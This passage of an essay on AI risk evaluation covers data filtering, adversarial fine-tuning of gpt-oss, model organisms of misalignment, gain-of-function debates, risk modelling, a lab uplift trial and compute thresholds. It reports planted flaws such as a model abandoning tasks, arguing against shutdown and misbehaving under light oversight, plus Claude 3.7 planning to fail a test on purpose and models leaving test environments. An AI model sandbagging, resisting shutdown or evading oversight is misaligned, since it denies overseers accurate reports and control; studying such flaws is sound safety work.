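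Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.06 per cent of the original training text. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't much, and that someone equipped to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands. They think good text on the subject would be harder to get, since the dataset and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

The filtered models also answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. So in this recipe, the models needed the removed text to remember hazardous facts, but not to use them. A model with a search engine might not need to remember them, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search engine without the model. They found a method that stopped models from using such passages, but no defence worked against someone who both trained the model further and supplied the passage.

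Filtering seems to work much less well on tendencies than on knowledge. Other researchers filtered out toxic text and found that their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without any precise knowledge. If so, removal tests can help regulators with questions about a system's knowledge, but much less with those about its tendencies.

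Nobody has shown that the result holds for much larger models. A model that is good enough at ordinary biology might infer some of the missing facts, and a test at 6.9 billion parameters can't rule that out.

### Adding training to estimate a ceiling

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find out in advance how dangerous other people could make OpenAI's gpt-oss model by training it further after OpenAI published its weights. They trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity, assuming an attacker with technical expertise and at least $1 million to spend on computing.

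They compared the results with OpenAI's o3, whose weights are private, and with three models that anyone could already download (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). OpenAI had rated o3 below its High threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats.

In biology, the extra training raised scores substantially on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. The model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and lost on the others. On tests by SecureBio, an outside group, the two scored about the same. In cybersecurity, the training made little difference, and the model never completed a simulated network attack without hints. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly. Among the downloadable models, it was usually the best at biology, but not by much. An internal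 safety group concluded that it had not reached the High threshold, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and OpenAI released the original model.

The experiment is good evidence that this extra training isn't enough to give this model High capability. It doesn't show the most the model could do, because someone else might train it better. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had fairly little training data and simple tools, and that restoring hazardous text the developers had filtered out might have helped.

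They also warn against relying too much on comparisons with existing models. If each of ten releases is three points better than the best model already available, each one adds little risk, but together they add 30 points.

One of their results is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, although the two seem to conflict. OpenAI had given gpt-oss about half as much biology text as o4-mini, another of its models, yet they did about equally well in biology once both had stopped refusing. If a fact appears in 100 documents and a developer removes half, the model can still learn it from the other 50. gpt-oss and o4-mini are also different models, so comparing them shows the effect of removing text less clearly than a true removal test would.

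### Model organisms

Biologists study human diseases in model organisms such as mice and fruit flies. In 2023 Hubinger and colleagues proposed studying AI misalignment in a similar way. Researchers would deliberately give a small model a flaw that more capable systems might develop, then study how it arises and how to detect or remove it.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and it also began giving harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. When they changed the training requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the wider misbehaviour did not appear. Because the code was the same, insecure code alone was not enough to cause the misbehaviour, and the apparent purpose for writing it also mattered.

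*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tests methods that make a model's behaviour more consistent, using four flaws: Betley and colleagues' flaw, relying on misleading patterns in the training data, exploiting loopholes to earn reward, and agreeing with users who are wrong. As the title indicates, such training can entrench a flaw instead of removing it. Developers would rather learn this from a model with a planted flaw than from a product with an unknown one.

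For *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), researchers made five model organisms from an 8-billion-parameter model. One stops about 25 to 60 per cent of the way through a list of tasks. Another gives practical-sounding arguments against shutting AI systems down. All five misbehave only when their instructions suggest light oversight. The researchers also trained a control for each organism on the same requests but with good answers, so any difference between the two comes from the answers, not the subject of the requests.

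These addition tests show that a certain kind of training is enough to produce a flaw. They don't show that ordinary training produces it, or that a method that finds planted flaws would also find natural ones. Five is also a small sample, since a method that detects only 55 per cent of such flaws would still find all five about one time in 20.

### The dispute over dangerous viruses

Virologists have argued for years about whether to make dangerous viruses in order to study them. H5N1 bird flu has killed about 60 per cent of people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spreads from person to person. In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, reported making versions that could spread between ferrets. The researchers wanted to identify genetic changes that health authorities could look for in wild viruses, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*.

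People call this *gain-of-function* research because it gives a virus a new or stronger property. In the terms used for AI models, it is an addition test. It showed that a few mutations were enough for the virus to spread between ferrets, which nobody could have proved without making the virus. It did not show whether the virus would spread efficiently between people.

*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimates the danger of such experiments by multiplying four quantities.

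| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Chance that a high-security laboratory infects someone in a year | 0.2% (4 infections in 2,044 laboratory-years) |
| Chance that the infection spreads worldwide | 5 to 60% |
| Share of the world's 7 billion people infected | 24 to 38% |
| Share of infected people who die | 1 to 60% |

A laboratory would then have a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance per year of starting a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. (They give the lowest death toll of a pandemic as 2 million, but their inputs imply about 17 million, which also fits their final estimate better.) Using accident records from one US institute instead, they estimated 10,000 to over 10 million expected deaths for each year of full-time work by one person.

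They offered the calculation as an illustration for others to challenge. The true risk might be lower because laboratories vaccinate their staff and because a ferret virus may not spread among people. It might be higher because some countries have looser standards.

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, accepted the challenge. None of the infections in the US records involved a virus, so he started from less than one infection in 70,000 person-years of work and then reduced the risk step by step:

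- by a factor of 10 for airtight cabinets, training and other precautions;
- by 65 per cent for vaccination;
- by 80 per cent for prompt treatment with antiviral drugs.

He took the 5 to 60 per cent chance that an infected worker would start an outbreak and divided it by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus, by another 100 for quarantine, and by 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets. With ten people working in his laboratory, he expected an infection to spread to others far less than once in 33 billion years.

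The two estimates differ by a factor of millions, although both sides started from the same US accident records. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called Fouchier's factors of 10 and 100 arbitrary. They pointed out that seeing no infections in *n* laboratory-years is consistent with a rate as high as 3/*n*. For 2,044 laboratory-years that is about 0.15 per cent, only slightly below their starting figure of 0.2 per cent. The US rate already reflects vaccination and treatment for many pathogens, so Fouchier had partly counted those protections twice.

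They also had a more basic objection. In three recent US accidents, staff had sent dangerous material to other laboratories, believing it was harmless. Nobody at the receiving laboratory would have been using Fouchier's airtight cabinets or subject to his quarantine, so a single mistake could invalidate most of his factors at once.

The same point follows from the formula of Ord and colleagues. If Fouchier's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, and the yearly risk in that case is one in 10,000, the overall risk is about one in 10 million per year. That is small, but more than 3,000 times his figure.

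Fouchier's best argument was probably that a ferret virus may be fairly harmless to people, but the less dangerous it is to people, the less we can learn from it about a human pandemic. If only a quarter of ferret-adapted strains are dangerous to humans, the experiments are a quarter as risky, but health authorities who rely on the results will pursue harmless strains three times out of four.

The effect of a mutation also depends on the rest of the virus. One mutation that appeared repeatedly in the H5N1 experiments was thought to make flu more dangerous. But the 2009 pandemic virus spread around the world without it, and adding it to that virus made no detectable difference. AI developers can likewise be wrong when they assume that a result from one model applies to another.

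### Safer experiments

In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) appealed to the Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of research ethics. The Code permits experiments that risk human life only if safer methods can't provide the same benefits. For instance, virologists can study single viral proteins that can't spread, or compare strains already found in animals and people. Lipsitch and Galvani thought such methods would be safer and also better for surveillance and vaccine design.

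Supporters of the ferret experiments can reply that research sometimes brings unforeseen benefits. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that the money would otherwise fund different research, which might also bring unforeseen benefits. So the experiments should be compared with that other research rather than with doing nothing. This seems right, and it applies equally to AI.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid Gryphon Scientific for an independent assessment. Gryphon put the chance that an accident in US research of this kind would cause a global pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent per year, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. Even the low end, once in 50,000 years, is far more frequent than Fouchier's figure of once in 33 billion years for one laboratory, though Gryphon's estimate covers the whole country. Two of Gryphon's staff, Ritterson and Casagrande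 (2017), then called for basic research on laboratory safety in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*.

Small risks also add up. In 2017, 14 laboratories were modifying bird flu to spread through the air between mammals, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026). At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate, 14 laboratories would together have a 1.4 to 13 per cent chance of starting a pandemic within ten years.

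### US policy since the 2014 pause

US policy on gain-of-function experiments has gone from a pause to case-by-case review, and then to a ban on funding. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts that in 2014, US government laboratories sent out live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. That October, the government paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments on flu, SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review of each project that might produce an enhanced pandemic pathogen.

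The reviews were not very open. In January 2019 it emerged that the government had approved new experiments without telling the public, according to *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*.

A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). They missed the deadline, and a former NIH adviser told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The government released the new policy on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late.

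The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent spread more easily or resist vaccines. An independent body must review any project that could have such an outcome before a federal agency can fund it. Scientists who unexpectedly find that their work may fall under the ban must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

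The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even to design new agents, unless the work involves people or institutions on a list of foreign concerns. The funding ban also doesn't apply to privately funded research at institutions that take no federal money. Most frontier AI development is privately funded, so a similar ban on federal funding wouldn't cover most of it.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

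A modified flu virus is dangerous because of the property virologists want to study. AI researchers can often avoid this problem by putting a worrying tendency into a weak system. The 8-billion-parameter model that argues against shutdown is too weak to do much to prevent it.

Researchers can't avoid building a dangerous system when the property they are studying is itself a dangerous ability. OpenAI's biology version of gpt-oss is therefore a closer counterpart to the ferret virus than most model organisms are. Weak models also have a drawback like the one Lipsitch and Inglesby found in harmless ferret strains. If a flaw appears only in systems that can make long-term plans, researchers have to study it in one of those systems, and the break-in at Hugging Face showed that capable systems can get out of a test environment.

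A virus copies itself in whoever it infects, so one unnoticed infection can start an outbreak. A small model usually spreads only if someone copies it, but anyone who obtains the weights can make perfect copies almost for free, and nobody can recall them once they are public. So researchers who make a dangerous model need to worry more about theft and publication than about ordinary accidents, at least until models can replicate by themselves. OpenAI did not release its specially trained versions of gpt-oss. O'Brien and colleagues released their models, which know less about hazards than ordinary ones, but withheld their dataset of filtered text.

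In both fields, published findings can help others build something worse. In 2011, a US advisory board recommended against publishing the H5N1 papers because it worried that the details could help someone make a weapon. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, all the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in nature, though not together in one strain. The experiment revealed which existing parts to combine, and a study of AI pollution might do the same.

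The risk from publication depends on the kind of test. A successful addition test is close to a recipe for making a model dangerous, so Wallace and colleagues published only a general description of their training. A removal test mainly helps developers who want a safer model, although others could also learn from it which text to put back. Most model organisms so far, such as a model that abandons its tasks halfway, would be of little use to a criminal. But a reliable way to make a model hide misbehaviour until oversight is light could help someone sabotage a model, so researchers should probably be more careful about publishing that.

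## Combining measurements, models and expert judgement

No test measures how likely a model with a given score is to cause a catastrophe. Evaluators can measure how many virology questions a model answers correctly, but they can't release many such models to see how often epidemics follow. Someone has to judge how much the score matters, using theory, past accidents and whatever tests exist. Critch and Krueger expected that researchers would have to combine evidence in this way, and there are now some procedures for doing it.

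### Thought experiments and present systems

In a series of essays in 2022, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt described two ways of thinking about future AI. The engineering approach, as he called it, starts from present systems and expects their problems to continue or get worse. The philosophical approach imagines a very advanced system and reasons about what it would do. Steinhardt mostly took the engineering approach at first, but he came to think that most machine-learning researchers greatly underrate thought experiments and that people who take the philosophical approach underrate data.

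Steinhardt objects to pure extrapolation because a trend line can miss emergent behaviour, which a thought experiment can sometimes predict. For example, a system that is extremely good at producing likely text should repeat common falsehoods, because likely text isn't always true. Language models do this, though the prediction is easier to make in hindsight than it would have been in advance. In *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes*, Steinhardt considers deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. He is usually sceptical of such stories at first, but less so when he remembers how much systems change as they grow.

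Thought experiments are unreliable about details. Early ones described a single AI system far more powerful than any other technology of its day, whereas Steinhardt expected many systems with a continuous range of abilities. If we treat a system as a perfect optimiser, we ignore nearly everything researchers know about neural networks, and the resulting predictions can be too vague to act on.

*Anchor Weights for ML* expresses preferences as numerical weights: 4 for present machine-learning systems, 3 for complex systems such as ecosystems and organisations, 2 for thought experiments and 0.3 for humans. It accepts that someone could instead give thought experiments twice the weight of present systems, but rejects favouring either by five to one, as it suggests many people implicitly do.

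One reader replied that he couldn't assign weights without a more specific question, since future systems will resemble humans in some respects and not in others. This seems right. An evaluator who wants to know how many facts a larger model will remember should mostly extrapolate from smaller ones, but weak systems that had no reason to hide anything reveal little about whether another system would hide an ability. Even then, evidence can later become available for what was only a thought experiment, as when evaluators read Claude 3.7's plan to fail a biology test on purpose.

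Steinhardt's weights are a reasonable guide to which ideas deserve attention, but nobody can turn them into the probability of a disaster.

### Building a risk model

For that, researchers have borrowed from industries such as nuclear power, where engineers also have to estimate the risk of accidents that have rarely or never happened. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, adapted their methods. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that AI companies set thresholds for what a model can do, when capability is only a source of risk. They propose six steps:

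1. Choose the scenarios. For cyberattacks, their lists of attackers, targets and methods give 560 combinations. They keep a few that are plausible, resemble past attacks, or might become possible because of AI.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that somebody can estimate.
3. Estimate each quantity as it would be without AI, using historical records where they exist.
4. Choose an indicator for each quantity, usually a benchmark whose tasks resemble that part of the attack.
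5. Ask experts how the quantity would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates, with their uncertainty, into an estimate of the whole risk.

For deliberate misuse, the quantities fit together like this:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × harm per success.

P(success) is itself the product of the probabilities that each link in the chain of events succeeds, given that the earlier links have succeeded.

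Dividing the chain into smaller steps makes each step easier for an expert to estimate and more likely to match a benchmark. But if experts picture different mechanisms for different steps, the product of their estimates may not describe any real attack. An expert who judges a whole attack may also allow for routes that nobody would have listed. Murray and colleagues therefore stop dividing when further division would add more error than it removes.

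Where there are no data, researchers use *structured expert elicitation*, a procedure for collecting estimates that is designed to limit overconfidence and deference to whoever speaks first. Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and says how confident they are that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss their answers to clear up ambiguous questions and share evidence, but the organisers don't press them to agree. After the discussion, the experts revise their estimates and the organisers combine them mathematically.

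SaferAI also tested whether a reviewer would accept its estimates without question. It falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, in a field with many past attacks for comparison.

### An invented example

Suppose that criminals want to cut off a town's water supply with the help of an AI model. All the numbers here are invented.

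| Link in the chain | Where the estimate comes from | Best guess | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The criminals get into the water company's network | Tests of the model on practice networks | 20% | 10–40% |
| Once inside, they reach the pump controls | A few past incidents and expert estimates | 15% | 5–45% |
| The staff fail to regain control in time | Expert estimates alone | 10% | 2–50% |

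The best guesses multiply to 0.2 × 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.003, so about 0.3 per cent of attempts succeed. To estimate how uncertain this result is, an analyst uses a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer draws a random value for each link, multiplies the three values, and repeats this many thousands of times. If each best guess is as likely to be too low by a given factor as too high, and the three errors are independent, 90 per cent of the products fall between about 0.04 and 2.4 per cent. With 50 attempts a year, the town could expect between one successful attack in 50 years and more than one a year.

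More testing would hardly narrow this range. Even if testers learned that the first probability was exactly 20 per cent, the result would still range from 0.04 to 2.1 per cent, because most of the uncertainty comes from the untested link.

The errors may not be independent, either. If the experts have underestimated the model in general, all three probabilities are too low. In the extreme case, where the errors always go in the same direction by equivalent amounts, the range widens to between 0.01 and 9 per cent. The middle value is still 0.3 per cent, but the average over all the simulated cases rises from about 0.6 to about 2 per cent because a few very high values raise it.

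Both ranges assume that the chain is right. If the criminals could bribe an employee instead, the simulation would miss it, so the analyst has to allow for that kind of error separately. Murray and colleagues believe that their simulations let them make claims about the total risk with high confidence. It would be safer to say that a simulation shows what the experts' estimates imply when combined consistently, but doesn't improve the estimates themselves.

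### Turning a benchmark score into a probability

SaferAI tried the hardest step in a small pilot. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts about one stage of an attack on a large American company, creating working malware. Professional forecasters had estimated a criminal group's chance of success without AI at 25 per cent.

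The indicator was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises whose difficulty is rated by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The researchers picked five exercises, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each, they asked experts how likely the group would be to succeed if that was the hardest exercise its AI model could solve. The experts thought the models available at the time would raise the group's chance of success to 30–35 per cent, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65 per cent.

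Much of that last range comes from a disagreement between two groups of experts, which the researchers could see only because they had split the experts up. For an exercise that took the fastest humans 42 minutes, one group's final estimates ran from 35 to 45 per cent. The other group's three estimates were all 27 or 28 per cent, though both groups had the same information. The first group argued that many criminals have little technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. The second argued that real malware involves many connected problems that an exercise leaves out, and that few people know how to use a model well.

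If the researchers had convened only the second group, they would have seen close agreement and might have taken it for accuracy. Discussion can help, as when one expert lowered their estimate for the easiest exercise from 75 to 30 per cent after hearing the others. But it can also draw people towards whichever argument their own group finds convincing.

The pilot's numbers are weak evidence about malware. Only seven experts answered every question, the researchers excluded the answers of two who had misunderstood, and participants had 15 minutes per exercise. Some also felt pushed to raise their estimate with each exercise because the exercises kept getting harder. Murray and colleagues think building more exercises of the same kind won't help, because the experts disagree about what success at an exercise means for a real attack. They recommend more direct measurements, such as *uplift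 studies*, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI.

### Forecasting an epidemic

Biology has both expert forecasts and a large uplift study. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3 per cent. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5 per cent assuming AI models had reached certain levels of ability, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems.

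A risk model needs a conditional estimate like this to connect a test result to a disaster, but nobody can check the estimate in time for it to be useful. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97 per cent if the true risk is 0.3 per cent a year, and still 86 per cent if it is 1.5 per cent. A decade without one would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower figure.

Forecasters can avoid this problem by choosing a question that can be answered sooner. In Google DeepMind's 2024 study of dangerous capabilities, forecasters predicted what language models would be able to do and how they would affect society. Murray and colleagues point out that the study measured the effect on society only indirectly, by the chance that AI would rank among the public's top concerns in an opinion poll. A poll can settle that question, but people might worry about AI because of their jobs, so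 we would learn little about catastrophes from the result.

Forecasts of benchmark scores can also be checked quickly, and forecasters have mostly been too cautious about them. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026 that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The virology condition seems to be an example. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that outperform experts on such tests also help beginners in a real laboratory.

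### A trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues recruited people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance in a Massachusetts laboratory, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus as a proxy. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

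The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), so two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI reducing a novice's chance of success to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be, or raising it to more than two and a half times as high.

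The trial was too small for tasks this hard. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the success rate they saw without AI, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Some results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69 per cent of people succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of those steps. Using a statistical model that pools all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

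Several observations suggest why the models didn't help more. The models often gave participants wrong information for the DNA task. People in the AI group thought less of the models' help as the weeks went by, while people in the other group increasingly believed that AI would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. People who used AI more were not noticeably better at growing cells, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work.

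This is the best evidence so far on how well a strong test score predicts results outside the test, and it fits the argument of SaferAI's second group of experts. It doesn't settle the question for newer models. GPT-5 reached the participants only in the second half of the trial, and models have improved a lot since. Completion required all three core tasks, so a model that only stopped making mistakes about DNA could raise the completion rate sharply. People are also getting more practice with AI, and later tools may do more of the work for them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

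Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for a real novice. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into a single project. The trial could therefore underestimate how much current models help and overestimate what a beginner could achieve alone.

### Comparing the forecasts with the trial

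The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median predictions of 30 *superforecasters* (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The last column of the table is the second figure divided by the first.

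| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.00 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The superforecasters predicted the success rates most accurately, and the virologists did worst, although they knew most about laboratory work. But the virologists came closest on the ratio, which is what a regulator needs to know about AI. Their estimate of 1.33 almost matches the 1.32 from Hong and colleagues' pooled model for the core tasks. This may well be luck, since there were only 17 virologists. Still, the trial does not justify ignoring specialists when regulating AI.

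The trial clearly refutes the forecast that 27 per cent of the AI group would succeed, which would have meant about 21 people, when only four did. The results are still consistent with the forecast that AI would roughly double a novice's chances, because a ratio of 2.25 lies inside the confidence interval.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does a trillion dollars of damage. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent before the forecasters saw the trial's result and 0.2 per cent afterwards. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. If a hypothetical repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent of people succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, their median would rise only to 0.7 per cent. The forecasters evidently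 thought that a novice's skill in the laboratory is one of several factors in the risk.

The median does not show how widely the forecasters disagreed. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at least 200 times as high, at 1 per cent or more. The range narrowed a lot after they had seen the trial and one another's answers. They may have learned something from the trial, or simply moved towards one another, as the experts in SaferAI's groups did.

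The median of only 0.3 per cent is also odd. Experts in the earlier study had said that the risk would be five times as high once models reached certain abilities, and by the time of the later survey models had gone a long way towards at least one of them. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different questions, and the earlier one combined several conditions, so the answers don't strictly conflict. But a regulator who had written the earlier conditional estimate into a rule would have raised the alarm over a test score that apparently didn't worry the later panel much.

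After seeing the result, the forecasters predicted that 7 per cent of the AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11 per cent in 2030. These predictions are close to the one result the forecasters had. They may be right, but the forecasters' record does little to show whether they are, since forecasters overestimated AI in the laboratory and underestimated it on benchmarks.

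### What the EU asks of developers

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) asks developers who sign it to combine four kinds of work when they assess a serious risk. In the case of an epidemic, they would fit together roughly like this:

- *Information not specific to the model* includes the history of laboratory accidents, expert forecasts, and Hong and colleagues' trial of older models.
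- *Model evaluations* show how well the developer's own model does at tasks such as troubleshooting experiments.
- *Risk modelling* sets out the chain of events from that ability to an outbreak.
- *Risk estimation* puts a probability and a severity on the result.

It makes sense to combine evaluations with general information, even though each is weak. A developer that ran only the evaluations would have a score without knowing what harm to expect from a model with that score, and one that used only general information could miss a large difference between its own model and earlier ones.

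It is harder to say how well combining these sources works in practice. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues still described methods for assessing AI risks as underdeveloped. They also noted that few recorded harms can be traced directly to AI, which makes it difficult to check a risk model against events.

The Code covers four kinds of systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. SaferAI designed its method for all four but has tested it mainly on cyberattacks, where analysts have many past cases. Loss of control is the closest of the four to prepotence, and the one for which the method has the least evidence. Analysts have no baseline, because the risk doesn't exist without AI, and no past cases to count, so nearly every number has to come from experts.

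Numbers may be better than words for describing risks. If a developer calls a risk "significant", nobody can later show that it was wrong. If it predicts that AI will multiply the damage from cyberattacks by ten and the damage stays the same, a regulator can ask which step in its estimate was wrong. There are no yearly damage figures for loss of control, but developers could make similar predictions about smaller failures, such as how often a model gets out of a test environment.

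## Turning the evidence into limits on developers' resources

Regulators can't use a risk model that starts from test scores to decide which developers to watch, because the tests require a finished system. Critch and Krueger wanted criteria that outsiders could apply to a developer's resources, and lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute as the criterion.

### Why regulators count training compute

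In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give several reasons for this choice. Training compute is a single number, which a developer can work out from a model's design and the amount of training data. An Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so 10,000 of them would take about a year to reach 10^26. Developers plan such expensive runs carefully and can estimate the total before they start. The company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model or its data.

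The compute used in a training run also roughly indicates its cost. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million in 2024, and a run of 10^25 about $7 million. A threshold at either level therefore exempted nearly all universities and small firms.

Most importantly, compute is related to danger, though only indirectly. More compute lowers a model's loss, a lower loss usually makes the model more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. Because these relationships are imperfect, Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk and recommend it only as an initial filter. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold would notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would determine what protection it needs. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) similarly says that laws use compute mainly because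 it offers an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, thinks compute thresholds are likely to fail even as a filter. She points out that small models increasingly beat large ones. On one public leaderboard, the best score by a model with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. Compute totals also don't reflect the effects of safety training, so two models with the same total can differ greatly in risk.

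Her comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they look, because they concern size, and a small model can use as much training compute as a large one if its developer trains it on much more text. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been those with the most training compute, so new dangers should appear in them first. Both sides can be right, since a threshold may catch the first model with a dangerous ability but miss models that acquire the same ability with less compute a year or two later.

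Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that changes over time. Each year, regulators would examine the top 5 to 10 per cent of models on an index that combines compute with tests of the risks they care about. This would give them a steady workload and let them build expertise. But a ranking only compares models with each other, so regulators would examine the top tenth even if every new model were harmless, and would miss most of the dangerous models if half were dangerous.

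### The numbers in law

| Law | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as California's | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
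| Illinois' SB 315 | Largely in line with the other two states | First duties on 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

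The state laws mainly require companies to publish and report information. Large developers in New York will have to publish a safety framework. They will also have to send the state a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). These summaries matter because a model can do harm before its developer releases it. The deadline for reporting critical incidents is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois also requires independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws together a de facto national standard.

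Hooker found that no policy had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a larger or smaller threshold. Heim and Koessler can explain the two thresholds only by comparing them with the models of the time. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26, so the US order covered only future models, whose abilities were hardest to predict. The EU's threshold also covered the most advanced existing models, such as GPT-4. No one had found that danger begins at either threshold, and the states reused the US figure after AI had advanced.

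The one threshold aimed at a particular danger worked no better than the general ones. The US order set it at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. According to Hooker, one such model exceeded it sixfold but did not appear any more dangerous than its predecessors.

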